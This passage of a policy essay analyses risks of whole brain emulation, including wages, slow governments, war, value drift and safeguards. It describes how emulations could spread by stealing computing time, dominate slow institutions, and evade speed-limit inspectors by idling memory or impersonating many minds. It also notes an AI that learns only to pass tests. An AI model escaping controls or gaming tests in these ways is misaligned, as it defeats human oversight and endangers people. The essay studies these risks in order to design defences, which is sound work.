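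Caplan offers no figures. Even if he were right, the household in the example could manage, since doubling every two years would be enough. The first few years would probably be the most dangerous, because emulations would already have pushed down pay but new factories and power stations would not yet have raised everyone's returns.

Labour's share of national income, which economists often follow, would not show the danger to biological humans. Hanson expects wages' share of world income to rise even while biological humans earn nothing, because emulations' wages count too. Pay in the first occupations that emulations entered would be a better warning. If that pay fell whenever hardware got cheaper, workers in other occupations could expect the same.

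Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* raises a more basic objection to living on capital, which is that very clever emulations would find a way to take biological humans' investment income, leaving the humans to depend on welfare or die out. Hanson replies that people rarely rob or kill retirees. But retirees vote, many have working children, and most workers expect to retire one day. Emulations would not expect to become biological humans, though many would remember having been one. Hanson thinks they would feel gratitude towards humans but not respect. Biological humans' savings would therefore be safe only as long as they had enough political power to protect them.

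### Fast minds and slow governments

Courts, legislatures and elections work in calendar time. The table lists some typical intervals between official decisions and how much subjective time each would give an emulation to prepare for the next decision.

| Official process | Calendar time | At a factor of 5 | At a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent court order | 1 day | 5 days | 2.7 years |
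| Public consultation on a new rule | 60 days | 10 months | 164 years |
| Lawsuit | 18 months | 7.5 years | 1,500 years |
| Gap between elections | 4 years | 20 years | 4,000 years |

Suppose a regulator proposes that every data centre report how many emulations it runs. In 60 days, an emulated legal team running at 1,000 times human speed would have 164 subjective years to look for loopholes, draft a rival bill and work out what each legislator wants. At five times human speed, it would have ten months. A large company can already get a similar advantage by hiring five times as many lawyers. Early emulations would therefore add to the existing problem of lobbying, and a new problem would arise only with much faster ones.

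However, the team must do more than plan. It must also file documents, move money and persuade legislators who think at human speed, and extra speed does little to shorten those steps. Officials can also choose which side has to wait. If the law forbids a new data centre until a regulator approves it, a fast company must wait for that approval, however much it plans in the meantime. But the company can act many times before the regulator responds if the law allows anything that nobody has yet banned.

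Governments could also employ emulations, but biological officials might then lose power less visibly. A minister whose emulated staff produced a century of analysis overnight could read only a summary, and would have to trust its authors. She would still sign every decision, but her staff would have made most of them. Regular audits could detect this by recording how often officials reject their emulated advisers' proposals and how long they spend on each one. If officials approved nearly everything within minutes, they would no longer be governing in any useful sense.

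Copying would also strain the rule of one person, one vote, to a degree that depends on the price of hardware. If running a copy cost $4 an hour, a clan that needed a million more votes could run a million new copies throughout polling day for $96 million. At 2026 prices, this would cost $960 billion. A minimum voting age of 18 would not help if the law measured age in subjective years, because a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would reach 18 in a week.

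A country could instead give one vote to each original person, however many copies that person has. This would preserve biological humans' majority but leave billions of emulations with almost no say.

Biological humans might lose their rights even if they kept their votes. A commenter in the online discussion *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in* argues that democracies are stable partly because the public could overthrow the government. Emulations on private servers couldn't do that, so the commenter expects governments to stop defending emulations' rights over time. The same reasoning applies to biological humans who no longer do any necessary work and could not win a fight.

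Governments protect some people with very little leverage, such as young children and severely disabled people, so power can't be the only reason governments protect people. But those people have relatives and carers who can vote. Biological humans would be in a similar position only if many emulations still thought of them as family.

### War, theft and computer security

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), by Sandberg and the computer scientist Peter Eckersley, concluded that the risk depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal.

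Stolen computing time would be unusually valuable to an emulation, because it could fill a data centre it had broken into with copies of itself, and those copies could help it break into the next one. An army that captures a factory still needs people who are willing to run it.

Suppose each copy needs one subjective month to break into another data centre. This takes six days at 5 times human speed and 44 minutes at 1,000 times. Sending the copy over a 100-gigabit link takes a further 3.2 days at either speed. Ten doublings, which turn one intruder into 1,024, would take 93 days for the slower emulation and 33 for the faster one. A mind 200 times faster therefore spreads only about three times as fast, unless it has better links.

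On hardware like today's, 1,024 intruders would need about 20 million chips, half the world's projected stock at the end of 2026. Each intruder would draw 14 megawatts, which an owner would surely notice. On hardware 10,000 times cheaper, each would need the equivalent of two of today's chips and could hide much more easily. This is one reason to accept Eckersley and Sandberg's view that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, while computers were still slow enough to make its effects more gradual.

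They add, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. More people's scans would then be ready when emulation first worked, so the initial population of emulations would be larger, and it would presumably be harder for a few minds to dominate from the start. The right policy on publishing emulation methods also depends on how secure computers are.

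Thieves could steal minds as well as computing time. *If Uploads Come First* warns that pirates who stole a single copy of someone might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. If the victim ran a power grid's control system, the danger would extend to everyone who relied on the grid. The thieves could question her copies about the system's weaknesses. They could also test a thousand lies, each on a fresh copy, then use the most successful one on the version of her still at work.

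War between states could become more likely too. If a first strike would be decisive, each side has a reason to race for the ability to strike first, and may mistake the other's defences for preparations to attack. Fast emulations might also leave human leaders too little time to negotiate. Biological humans could start a war out of fear or anger over lost wages.

A rapid shift in power is dangerous even when both sides would prefer peace. Suppose biological humans would have a 60% chance of winning a war today but only a 10% chance in a year. Emulations could promise to respect human property, but in a year nobody could make them keep that promise. Some human leaders might therefore decide to fight while they could still win. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it would be worse the faster emulations gained power.

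Hanson sees no clear military consequences beyond the general risks of rapid change. A soldier with a backup needn't fear death, but Hanson regards this as just another form of cheap labour, which doesn't settle whether attack costs more than defence. His argument is reasonable for tanks and missiles but weaker for computer attacks, where a successful attacker gains the means to make more attackers. In his book, Hanson expects emulations' poverty to make war more likely, their greater age to make it less likely, and their huge cities to lead to fewer small wars but more big ones. Scientific American notes that a few large bombs could destroy the whole population of such cities, which might make an enemy more willing to strike first.

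Hanson also doubts that emulations would rebel. He says short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they don't, because some of their best friends are tall and another group might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he recommends letting emulations live, work and trade with everyone else. However, this integration would be difficult if emulations ran 1,000 times faster than humans, as he forecasts, since few friendships would survive that difference in speed.

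Caplan thinks the outcome depends on what emulations are like. If employers chose to emulate people with robot-like personalities, biological humans would stay in charge of politics and business. But if emulations were psychologically like most people, he expects they would do terrible things to the first generation of biological humans they met. He argues that a small risk of conflict in each generation of emulations adds up to a very high risk over one human generation. The table shows this effect if each generation of emulations lasts 25 subjective years and carries the same risk.

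| Speed-up factor | Emulation generations in 25 calendar years | Chance of conflict if each carries a 0.1% risk | If each carries a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The result for a factor of 1,000 depends on treating each generation's risk as independent, which probably exaggerates the danger. If good courts and shared investments kept the peace for one generation, they would probably still be in place nine calendar days later, when the next one grew up. Many causes of war, such as a failed harvest or a new weapon, also arise in calendar time. But Caplan expects the risk to rise over the generations, as emulations develop their own identity and social circles. The danger would also become serious in much less than 25 years. Over the two calendar years that Hanson's era of emulations might last, a 1% risk per generation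 would still compound to about 55%.

Before any war, owners could track how much computing time thieves took and how long the thefts went unnoticed. Eckersley and Sandberg's main condition for safety would probably hold if owners usually found an intruder within hours, but it would already have failed if stolen emulations ran for months in data centres that their owners believed were secure.

### Whether emulations would keep human values

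A faithful emulation of a kind person would start out kind. But the population of emulations could become less kind without any individual mind changing, because some people would allow many more copies of themselves than others. *If Uploads Come First* predicts that investors will lend to capable people who will accept low pay and a hard life, since they are the most likely to repay. If copies of such people started as 1% of the population and grew 10% faster than the rest in each round of copying, they would make up 54% after 50 rounds and over 99% after 100. If each round took one subjective year, 50 rounds would take only 18 days for emulations running 1,000 times faster than biological humans.

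Hanson expects this competition to favour emulations that care mainly about their lineage's long-term financial return. They would rarely have children and would readily accept deletion. These values aren't hostile to biological humans, but emulations that had given up every luxury to survive might well resent people who owned much of the world's capital and did no work.

Editing an emulation to make it more productive might also make it more indifferent to others, and long isolation could do similar harm. The effects of power are harder to predict, because most people never have the chance to show how they would behave if nobody could stop them. Bostrom warns that emulations might inherit people's darker motives or act abnormally in unfamiliar surroundings. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls creating a superintelligence through emulation "so obviously a bad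 idea".

Bostrom also gives reasons to think that emulation might be safer than other routes to human-level AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarises them: people have long experience predicting human minds, emulations would understand people too, and their motives and values should be similar to ours. It adds that people may not be able to predict minds that run much faster than their own. An employer who has known an employee for 20 years has good evidence of how she will behave next month. But if her emulation runs 1,000 times faster, it will live through 82 subjective years in that month, and no employer has seen how a person changes over that long without ageing.

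Copying also concentrates the risk of choosing an untrustworthy person. Suppose 5% of carefully chosen candidates would abuse great power. An organisation that appointed 1,000 different people would have about 50 abusers and 950 colleagues who might stop them. If it instead appointed 1,000 copies of one person, it would have a 95% chance of starting with no abusers and a 5% chance of starting with 1,000. The expected number of abusers is the same, but if the copied person were an abuser, nobody inside the organisation could stop them.

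*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo that supplied the earlier estimates of chips and costs, doubts that an emulation would be more trustworthy than purpose-built AI. Its author expects developers to have tested AI systems far more and to have a clearer view of their internal workings. This may be too generous to AI. Researchers could also read the state of every simulated neuron in an emulation, though these states might be harder to interpret. And an AI that behaves well in tests may have learned only how to pass them, whereas people already know roughly what a decent human being wants.

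A faithful emulation of a well-known person would therefore probably deserve more trust on its first day than an unfamiliar AI of similar ability. That advantage would shrink with each subjective century, round of editing and competition for hardware. Saved copies offer an unusually direct way to measure the change, because someone could wake a copy from the first day and ask whether it approved of what its successors were doing. If it was horrified, its successors' values had probably changed a lot, although some of them might just know things that the copy didn't.

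### Would emulations be the powerful ones?

All four dangers are greatest if emulations are the fastest and cheapest minds available, which may never happen. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) contrast the impressive progress of AI with the modest progress of emulation, which they say may be decades away if it is feasible at all. Participants in a 2011 workshop on AI risk had already put an 85% probability on brain-inspired AI arriving before emulation.

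The 2026 memo argues that emulations would take at least about a year to build even if human-level AI arrived tomorrow and helped with the work. AI could take over the image analysis, which would take human experts 300 billion hours for a whole brain at the rate of about three and a half hours per neuron they needed to correct the map of one cubic millimetre. But AI couldn't speed up the biological steps. Nerve cells grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and preparing a human brain for scanning takes at least several weeks. The builders would also want to emulate a whole mouse first. The memo's most optimistic total is six months, which assumes that everything works at the first attempt and that the builders have about $10 billion of equipment.

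By then, purpose-built AI would probably have improved further, and the emulation would compete poorly with it. A leading AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents. By the memo's estimate, an emulation would take several hours at $40,000 an hour, about a million times the cost. According to the memo, AI should stay ahead because evolution had to build brains from living cells and much of a brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought.

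Emulations would then have the same problem as biological humans. If AI could do a job for $1 an hour while an emulation's hardware cost $15 an hour, the emulation couldn't earn enough to pay for its hardware, and would have to live on savings or someone's support. Lost wages, slow governments and insecure computers would still threaten people, but AI systems or their owners would hold the power.

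The memo's conclusion assumes that AI progress doesn't stall just when AI becomes good enough to help build emulations, that an emulation needs the detailed model with thousands of chips, and that governments let AI development continue. The first assumption looks reasonable, since there is no obvious reason for AI to stall at that point, but the other two are less certain.

A halt to AI would help emulation only if it lasted long enough. The table shows how likely a halt is to last, assuming the same chance of collapse each year.

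| Yearly chance that the halt collapses | Chance that it lasts 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 1% |

The one-year column applies only if researchers are allowed to use human-level AI to build emulations but nobody is allowed to improve that AI further. If governments halted AI before it reached human level, researchers would have to follow something like Schons's schedule, with the first human emulation in the late 2040s at the earliest. The memo gives a rough guess of only about 1% for the chance that the world agrees on a halt and emulations then prove useful for safety.

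Much cheaper brain models could also reverse the conclusion. If a distilled emulation needed only the 10^15 operations per second that Carlsmith estimated would match the brain's abilities, its arithmetic would take about 15 H100 chips, which together cost $30 an hour. The memo assumes 8 to 16 chips for each copy of a leading AI model, so the two would cost about the same to run. An emulation would still lose most jobs if the AI did more work per hour, but it might win those that depended on a particular person's judgement. It would also have an advantage wherever the law required a human decision and counted emulations as human.

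### The second transition

Even if emulations came first, purpose-built AI would probably follow. Bostrom points out that the world would then go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Emulations also come first in Hanson's scenario, where other AI is less than halfway to human level when they arrive. The emulation economy then doubles many times before human-level AI appears, and Hanson thinks it quite unlikely that such an AI would improve explosively in one place and take over the world.

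Going through two transitions could still be safer if the first made the second much less dangerous. Suppose going straight to purpose-built AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a transition to emulations carries a 10% risk. Having emulations first then lowers the total risk only if it cuts the later risk from AI to below about 11%. If the emulation transition carried only a 5% risk, cutting the later risk to below about 16% would be enough.

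Emulations might achieve such a reduction. They would have more subjective time for safety research, and their speed would make it easier to supervise a fast AI. A society that had learned to protect its computers from rogue emulations would also be better prepared for rogue AI. But emulated engineers could speed up AI development as well as safety research, and a fast-growing economy would give them more chips.

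Work on emulation might also show AI developers how to copy a few of the brain's methods before anyone can copy a whole person. Eth (2017) notes that Bostrom considers this route to human-level AI more dangerous than either emulation or AI that is not modeled on the brain. The resulting system could have some of a brain's abilities without any particular person's values. The world would then face the risks of AI without the extra thinking time that emulations were supposed to provide.

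## Choosing safeguards and testing whether they would hold

Before anyone emulates a person, governments and charities have to decide whether to fund the research. People who fear the same catastrophe from AI disagree about whether they should.

### Whether to fund the research

Supporters of developing emulation before AI argue that emulations would have human values and that fast ones could help supervise AI. They also argue that companies would have less reason to invest in AI if emulations already did much of the same work. Salamon and Shulman don't think a world of emulations would be a stable end state, but they think it might help people build safe AI.

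In May 2023, thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to discuss whether this strategy could still work. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the answer depends on whether AI arrives very soon, whether a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and whether hurrying would create new risks. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome told the meeting that a project could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the cost of scanning at about $4 billion, even with optimised equipment.

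*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 forum essay, accepts that a true emulation would be very helpful but warns of the danger already described, that AI developers will borrow some of the brain's methods before anyone can copy a whole person. A company could, for example, take a model of how a patch of cortex learns, enlarge it and train it. The essay therefore predicts harm from solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem, and argues that a project is far more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

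Secrecy would probably not prevent this. The work would take many people many years, and staff who left would take the methods with them. Machine learning could make emulation easier, because builders could train the parts of the model they can't measure in the brain until the whole model performs well. But this would add abilities that never came from a human brain, which would remove the main reason to trust the emulation. The essay imagines a model that behaves like the original person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges because it doesn't learn the way a human does.

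Critics reply that AI companies are improving their systems quickly without help from brains. But an emulation would help with AI safety only if it could do something that AI couldn't. A successful project would have put that ability into a computer before it finished, and others could then take it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees that projects aimed at whole emulations would probably do harm, but he makes an exception for some wiring maps. He thinks the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, and that the danger lies in discovering this method. A wiring map would add little to the tens of thousands of papers already published on the mouse cortex, because it shows what an animal has learned rather than how it learns. Byrnes is more interested in the regions that produce inborn drives, such as loneliness and perhaps compassion. Developers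 could build a powerful AI without understanding these drives, but they might need to understand them to make it kind. The regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers describe about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map could show which groups to study first.

The essay's author gives this exception only a little credence. Many AI safety researchers have promised that their work would improve safety more than it sped up AI, and funders have been bad at telling which of them were right. Byrnes answers that funders should still judge each case, since nearly all safety research carries some risk of speeding up AI. His distinction at least lets them check whether a grant pays for work on drives or on learning. But an emulation also needs the learning rules, so the research he favours would not be enough to produce one.

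The memo estimates what early funding would buy. If human-level AI arrives in ten years, $100 million spent on emulation before then would bring the first emulation forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days, because AI would later redo most of the work better. Those nine days would matter only if governments had halted AI and the halt would otherwise have collapsed just before emulations were ready. If the halt has a chance *h* of collapsing each month, emulations take *T* months to build, and the money saves Δ months, the chance that the money makes the difference is about:

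h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is largest when *h* is 1/*T*. With *T* at 12 months, the maximum is 0.9%, which the memo lowers to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. It then multiplies that figure by a 1% chance that the world halts AI and emulations prove useful, and by a reduction of ten percentage points in the risk of catastrophe in that case. The $100 million would therefore reduce the risk by about three in a million. By the memo's estimate, the same money would bring AI forward by about a day.

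The memo finds both the benefit and the harm tiny because it expects the money to achieve little, whereas the forum essay considers research that makes real progress. A funder who thinks a project has a good chance of making progress should therefore worry more about partial emulations. The first visible sign of harm would probably be an AI company hiring the project's staff or releasing a system that learns the way the project's brain model does, and by then the funder could do nothing about it. Refusing a grant also has limited effect, since private investors can fund the work instead. The company Flourish reportedly has $500 million to look for the brain's core algorithm.

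### Whom to copy first

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume that the first emulation will inevitably become superintelligent, and they compare choosing whom to upload to choosing what sort of god people would like to have. They would not leave the choice to a popular vote. Their ideal candidate is a competent researcher who dislikes conflict, has been happy for a long time, and cares more about other people's welfare than about power or tradition.

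Feygin and colleagues borrow much of the procedure from earlier projects. NASA chose its first astronauts from volunteers and gave later recruits a year of instruction, including about 570 hours in the classroom. A similar year would let the project get to know its candidates and give them time to back out. The Human Genome Project barred its own laboratory staff from donating DNA because they might have felt pressure to volunteer. Feygin and colleagues would exclude staff and their relatives, along with anyone under 21 or over 65.

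The training year is probably the most useful of these measures. Someone who badly wants to be first can work out which answers score well on a personality test, but would find it harder to keep up an act for a year. Even a year of good behaviour is weak evidence of how a person would use great power, because candidates have none while the project is watching them. Long-term happiness is even weaker evidence, because a contented person can also be ruthless.

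How much it matters who is emulated first depends on the hardware. On a 20,000-chip machine, the first emulation would be one researcher thinking perhaps five times faster than other people, which would not give that person overwhelming power. The larger danger would come later, if the project made thousands of copies of that person because it already had the files. Emulating several very different people before making many copies of anyone would reduce that danger. Shulman suggests shaping the character of early emulations through selection, testing and cultivation, before competition between them changes the population.

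At first, only the project and its ethics board could enforce a careful choice. Feygin and colleagues argue that the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, would already apply. But a company in a race might ignore its board, and the clearest sign of that would be if the first person it emulated were its founder or largest investor.

### Consent after the scan

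People who gave DNA to the Human Genome Project could not withdraw it once it was in a public database. Feygin and colleagues worry that a donor for brain emulation could face the same problem, regretting the decision after the law had made it illegal to switch the emulation off. If the scan destroys the brain, only the emulation is left to regret the decision, and nobody can ask the donor what the agreement meant.

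The project would therefore need the emulation's consent as well. Someone from outside the project could ask the emulation in private, at fixed subjective intervals, whether it wanted to continue, pause or stop. If the answer is unclear, a pause is the safest response because the project can undo it. This safeguard fails if the outsider depends on the project for money or access. If nobody else may speak to the emulation, a long series of identical answers would be a warning sign.

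Suitable volunteers may also be hard to find. Many people willing to undergo a fatal scan would probably be dying already, and the age limit of 65 would exclude a lot of them. If the first human model is generic, as Schons expects, it will combine data from many people, none of whom agreed to become that particular mind. Eth places a generic model between a copied person and an AI that borrows features of the brain. There would therefore be less reason to expect it to share any known person's values, and choosing a candidate carefully would not protect anyone.

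### Testing at human speed

The memo allows 2 to 4 months to test an emulated mouse before anyone scans a human brain, assuming human-level AI is already doing the research. Tests that short would catch a method that fails quickly. A project that won second prize at Foresight Institute's workshop would start by emulating the simplest set of neurons that holds a memory, check that the memory survived, and then move to larger systems.

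A human donor could answer several hundred personal questions before the scan and leave the answers with a third party. Comparing them with the emulation's answers would test whether old memories survived. Teaching the emulation a new language would test whether it could still learn, which matters because a model with the wrong learning rules might still have perfect memories of life before the scan. The first year of tests should run in real time, so that staff can notice distress and respond before the emulation has lived through days of it.

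Real time is too slow for finding faults that take ten subjective years to appear. After the first year, the project could run one test copy at a factor of 5 while its other copies stayed at human speed. In two calendar years, the test copy would live through ten subjective years and the others through two. Many slow faults would therefore appear in the test copy first. At 2026 prices this would cost about $350 million a year. The test copy would be a person in a dangerous experiment and would have to agree to it. Because its life would differ from the others', a fault that depended on experience might still appear in them without warning.

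Good results from a few people would be weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If emulations of ten different people each ran for ten subjective years without trouble, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as one in four, at the 95% confidence level. A regulator could refuse to license higher speeds until more people had completed the test. But a developer paying $40,000 an hour for each machine would have reason to seek exceptions. The most likely failure is that the regulator grants a series of small ones, and the fast copies start work before the long test is finished.

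### Secure computers, and whether to publish the methods

Once emulations work, almost every other rule depends on computer security, because a thief who takes an emulation's file can run it without the limits set on its use. Owners could keep each mind encrypted and let it run only on registered machines. Sandberg urged the 2023 workshop to consider security early in development, because it is hard to add later. Owners have good reason to prevent thefts but less reason to report embarrassing ones, so regulators would need their own access to the machines' records. An unexplained rise in computing use elsewhere might be the first sign of a stolen copy.

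Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the choice between open and closed development also depends on computer security. Publishing the methods seems to make emulation safer if owners can secure the computers that run emulations, but may be more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They point to arguments that good security is achievable and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free software.

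A project could develop emulations openly by releasing its scanning methods and program code while keeping every scanned brain private. Rivals could catch up and outsiders could look for faults, but a thief would still have to steal a mind or scan one. Publication is also safer while hardware is expensive, because few criminals could afford to run a mind they had stolen or scanned.

The forum essay's argument instead supports secrecy before the first emulation, when published methods would mostly help AI developers. A compromise would be to keep work on the brain's learning rules private until an emulation exists, and then open the code to inspection. Somebody would have to enforce the change, because a company with a lead would have good reason to keep its code private. Publication also can't be reversed, so a government that opened the code and then found intruders throughout its computers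 could only try to secure the hardware.

### Spreading the ownership of capital

Broad ownership of capital is meant to keep biological humans from destitution when their wages fall. A government could buy shares across the world economy and give every household an equal stake that it couldn't sell. If the economy doubled every two years, a household spending $40,000 a year would need about $97,000 of capital. For a country with 30 million households, that comes to $2.9 trillion. The government would have to buy most of the shares before emulation raised their prices, and voters might see little reason to pay that early.

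Such a fund could fail without any theft if it owned mostly local companies while the growth happened abroad, or if a later government spent it. Officials could detect failure by checking whether payouts rose more slowly than rents and food prices for several years. Deciding who counts as a household is harder. If every emulation had an equal claim, a clan could make 30 million copies and halve everyone else's payout.

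### Votes and copies

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that many moral intuitions and practices depend on facts about human nature that may not hold for digital minds. They focus on minds that would have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* calls some of these minds "super-beneficiaries" because they would be much better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Digital minds could also far outnumber people.

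If the hardware for an emulation cost 64 cents per subjective hour, $40,000 would pay for about seven years of an emulated life, or for one year of the household's spending. A government that sent money wherever it bought the most well-being might give nearly all of it to emulations. If emulations can suffer, ignoring their claims could be just as bad. A country could avoid both results by guaranteeing biological humans a minimum income and dividing only the rest according to need.

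The same ease of copying makes voting rules vulnerable. One defence is to require anyone who makes a copy to give it enough capital to live on. At $4 an hour, running a copy in real time costs about $35,000 a year, which would take $750,000 of capital at today's rate of growth. Making a million extra voters would then require $750 billion in capital, compared with the $96 million it would cost to run them for one polling day. The rule would also prevent copies from exhausting public support. But rich clans could still multiply while poor emulations couldn't, and a clan might make each copy promise to return the money.

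A waiting period would be less restrictive. If copies could vote only after four calendar years, keeping a million of them running until they qualified would cost $140 billion, and running them faster would not shorten the wait. A clan that planned far enough ahead could still add that many voters. Biological humans might therefore also want their own legislative chamber with a veto over laws on their property and safety. Emulations would need a similar veto, and two vetoes could leave a fast-changing country unable to pass laws.

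Electoral officials would find it easier than other inspectors to catch illegal copies, because a copy has to come forward to vote. They could require proof of when each copy was made. A sudden rise in copying just before the registration deadline would suggest that somebody was making copies to win the election. The rules would have failed if the same few clans won whatever the other voters did.

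### Limiting speed

A speed limit would give courts and governments more time to respond, and would stop one mind from getting centuries ahead of everyone else. How fair it would be to emulations depends on how strict it is. A limit of 1 times human speed would raise the price of a subjective hour on the 20,000-chip machine from $8,000 to $40,000, and emulations that paid for their own hardware would bear that increase. A limit of 10 times would cost almost nothing on that machine, which can't run much faster anyway. Each emulation could still have ten years of experience for every year a biological human has.

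Limiting the computing power per mind would be less fair. If one builder's model needed 40,000 chips and another's needed 10,000, the same limit could slow the first mind but not the second, though neither mind had chosen its model. Computing power would also be a poor guide to speed, because the 20,000-chip machine uses the same chips at a speed factor of 1 as at a factor of 5.

#### Five states agree to a limit of 10

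In a hypothetical case, five states agree that nobody may run an emulation at more than 10 times human speed. Some years later, one of them secretly builds hardware that can run a mind at 1,000 times human speed. The table shows how much subjective time each mind gains before inspectors discover the violation.

| Time before discovery | Subjective time at the legal limit | Subjective time at a factor of 1,000 |
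|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 days | 2.7 years |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 19 years |
| 1 month | 10 months | 83 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 500 years |

Inspectors would have to find the illegal mind within four days to keep it from getting more than ten subjective years ahead of a legal one.

Waiting for experiments and test runs would reduce the benefit. The next table shows how much progress a single project would make in six months, measured by how long a person at human speed would need to do the same work. It uses the shares of thinking time assumed earlier for each kind of work.

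| Work | At the legal limit | At a factor of 1,000 | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proofs | 4.6 years | 45 years | 9.9 times |
| Writing software | 3.2 years | 8.2 years | 2.5 times |
| Laboratory biology | 9 months | 10 months | 7% |

Cheating would therefore be most tempting for code-breaking, computer attacks and military planning, and hardly worth the risk for new medicines. It would not give the state more total thought for each unit of computing, since a hundred legal minds running at a factor of 10 also produce 500 subjective years in six months. The illegal mind's only advantages are that it is better for work in which each step depends on the last, and that it saves the memory 99 other minds would need. Because a state could run many legal minds at once, stopping it from building up an enormous research staff would take a limit on total computing power as well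 as on speed.

#### What inspectors could measure

Electricity use would expose the violation only on inefficient hardware. At today's efficiency, a mind sped up by a factor of 1,000 would draw 2.8 gigawatts, about as much as three nuclear reactors produce. If chips became 1,000 times more efficient, it would draw 2.8 megawatts, as much as a small data centre. A hundred legal minds would draw the same amount, so meter readings wouldn't reveal whether the power was running them or the one illegal mind.

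Memory could help inspectors tell a hundred separate minds from a single fast one, since a hundred need about 350 petabytes and one needs 3.5. A site that used a lot of power but had little memory would be suspicious. However, the operator could install extra memory and leave it idle. Inspectors could then ask to speak to all hundred minds at once, though a single mind running at 1,000 times human speed would have time to impersonate them all.

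A sealed counter in each machine could measure speed more directly by recording how many simulation steps it completes. With a time step of 100 microseconds, an emulation at the legal limit of ten times human speed completes 100,000 steps a second, and one at 1,000 times human speed completes ten million. The operator could evade the limit by making each step cover more brain time, so inspectors would also have to check the program. A distilled network might have no comparable steps to count.

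None of these safeguards would work at a site that inspectors don't know about. The most promising place for controls would be the factories, because running an emulation at 1,000 times human speed needs specialised hardware that perhaps only a few companies could make. Inspectors could count each unit as it left the factory and check later that it was where the owner said. States would find this easiest to agree to before the hardware existed, because none of them would have to give anything up.

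The chance of discovery also determines how large a penalty the agreement needs. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding a hidden site each month, the site has a 53% chance of lasting six months. A state that benefits only if the site lasts that long would still gain on average unless the penalty were at least 1.1 times the benefit of success. With a 50% monthly chance of discovery, the site has less than a 2% chance of lasting six months, and a penalty of a sixtieth of the benefit would be enough. In practice the state would also benefit from the months before discovery, so the penalty would have to be larger.

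The other four states could cut off the violator's supply of chips, but they couldn't take back what its emulations had learned. They might also drop the limit to keep up with the violator, as Shulman expects countries to lift bans on superorganisms.

#### Inspectors made of loyal copies

Shulman's joint teams of loyal copies, described earlier as a way to enforce treaties, could also police a speed limit. A team would run inside an open-source program that protected its members from tampering. Each member could check incoming information and would have its own way to alert the world to a violation.

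The team inspecting fast minds might have to exceed the speed limit too. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed lives through a day in 86 seconds, which gives an inspector at the legal limit only 14 subjective minutes to follow it. The states would have to exempt the inspectors, and whoever controlled the inspectors would control the only minds legally allowed to run that fast.

Under Shulman's full proposal, monitors would watch people as well as machines, with up to one monitor per resident. At $15 an hour for each monitor, a country of ten million people would pay $1.3 trillion a year to run that many in real time. He says the same system could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Replacing the monitors with copies restored from saved states would keep them loyal to the agreement, but also to a bad government, because no monitor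 would serve long enough to change its mind.

The speed limit needs much less than this. Inspectors could visit declared data centres and hardware factories without observing anyone's private life, and the agreement could expire unless every state renewed it. This narrower system would miss some hidden sites, so the other states might learn of a violation only when the cheating state broke codes that everyone had thought secure.
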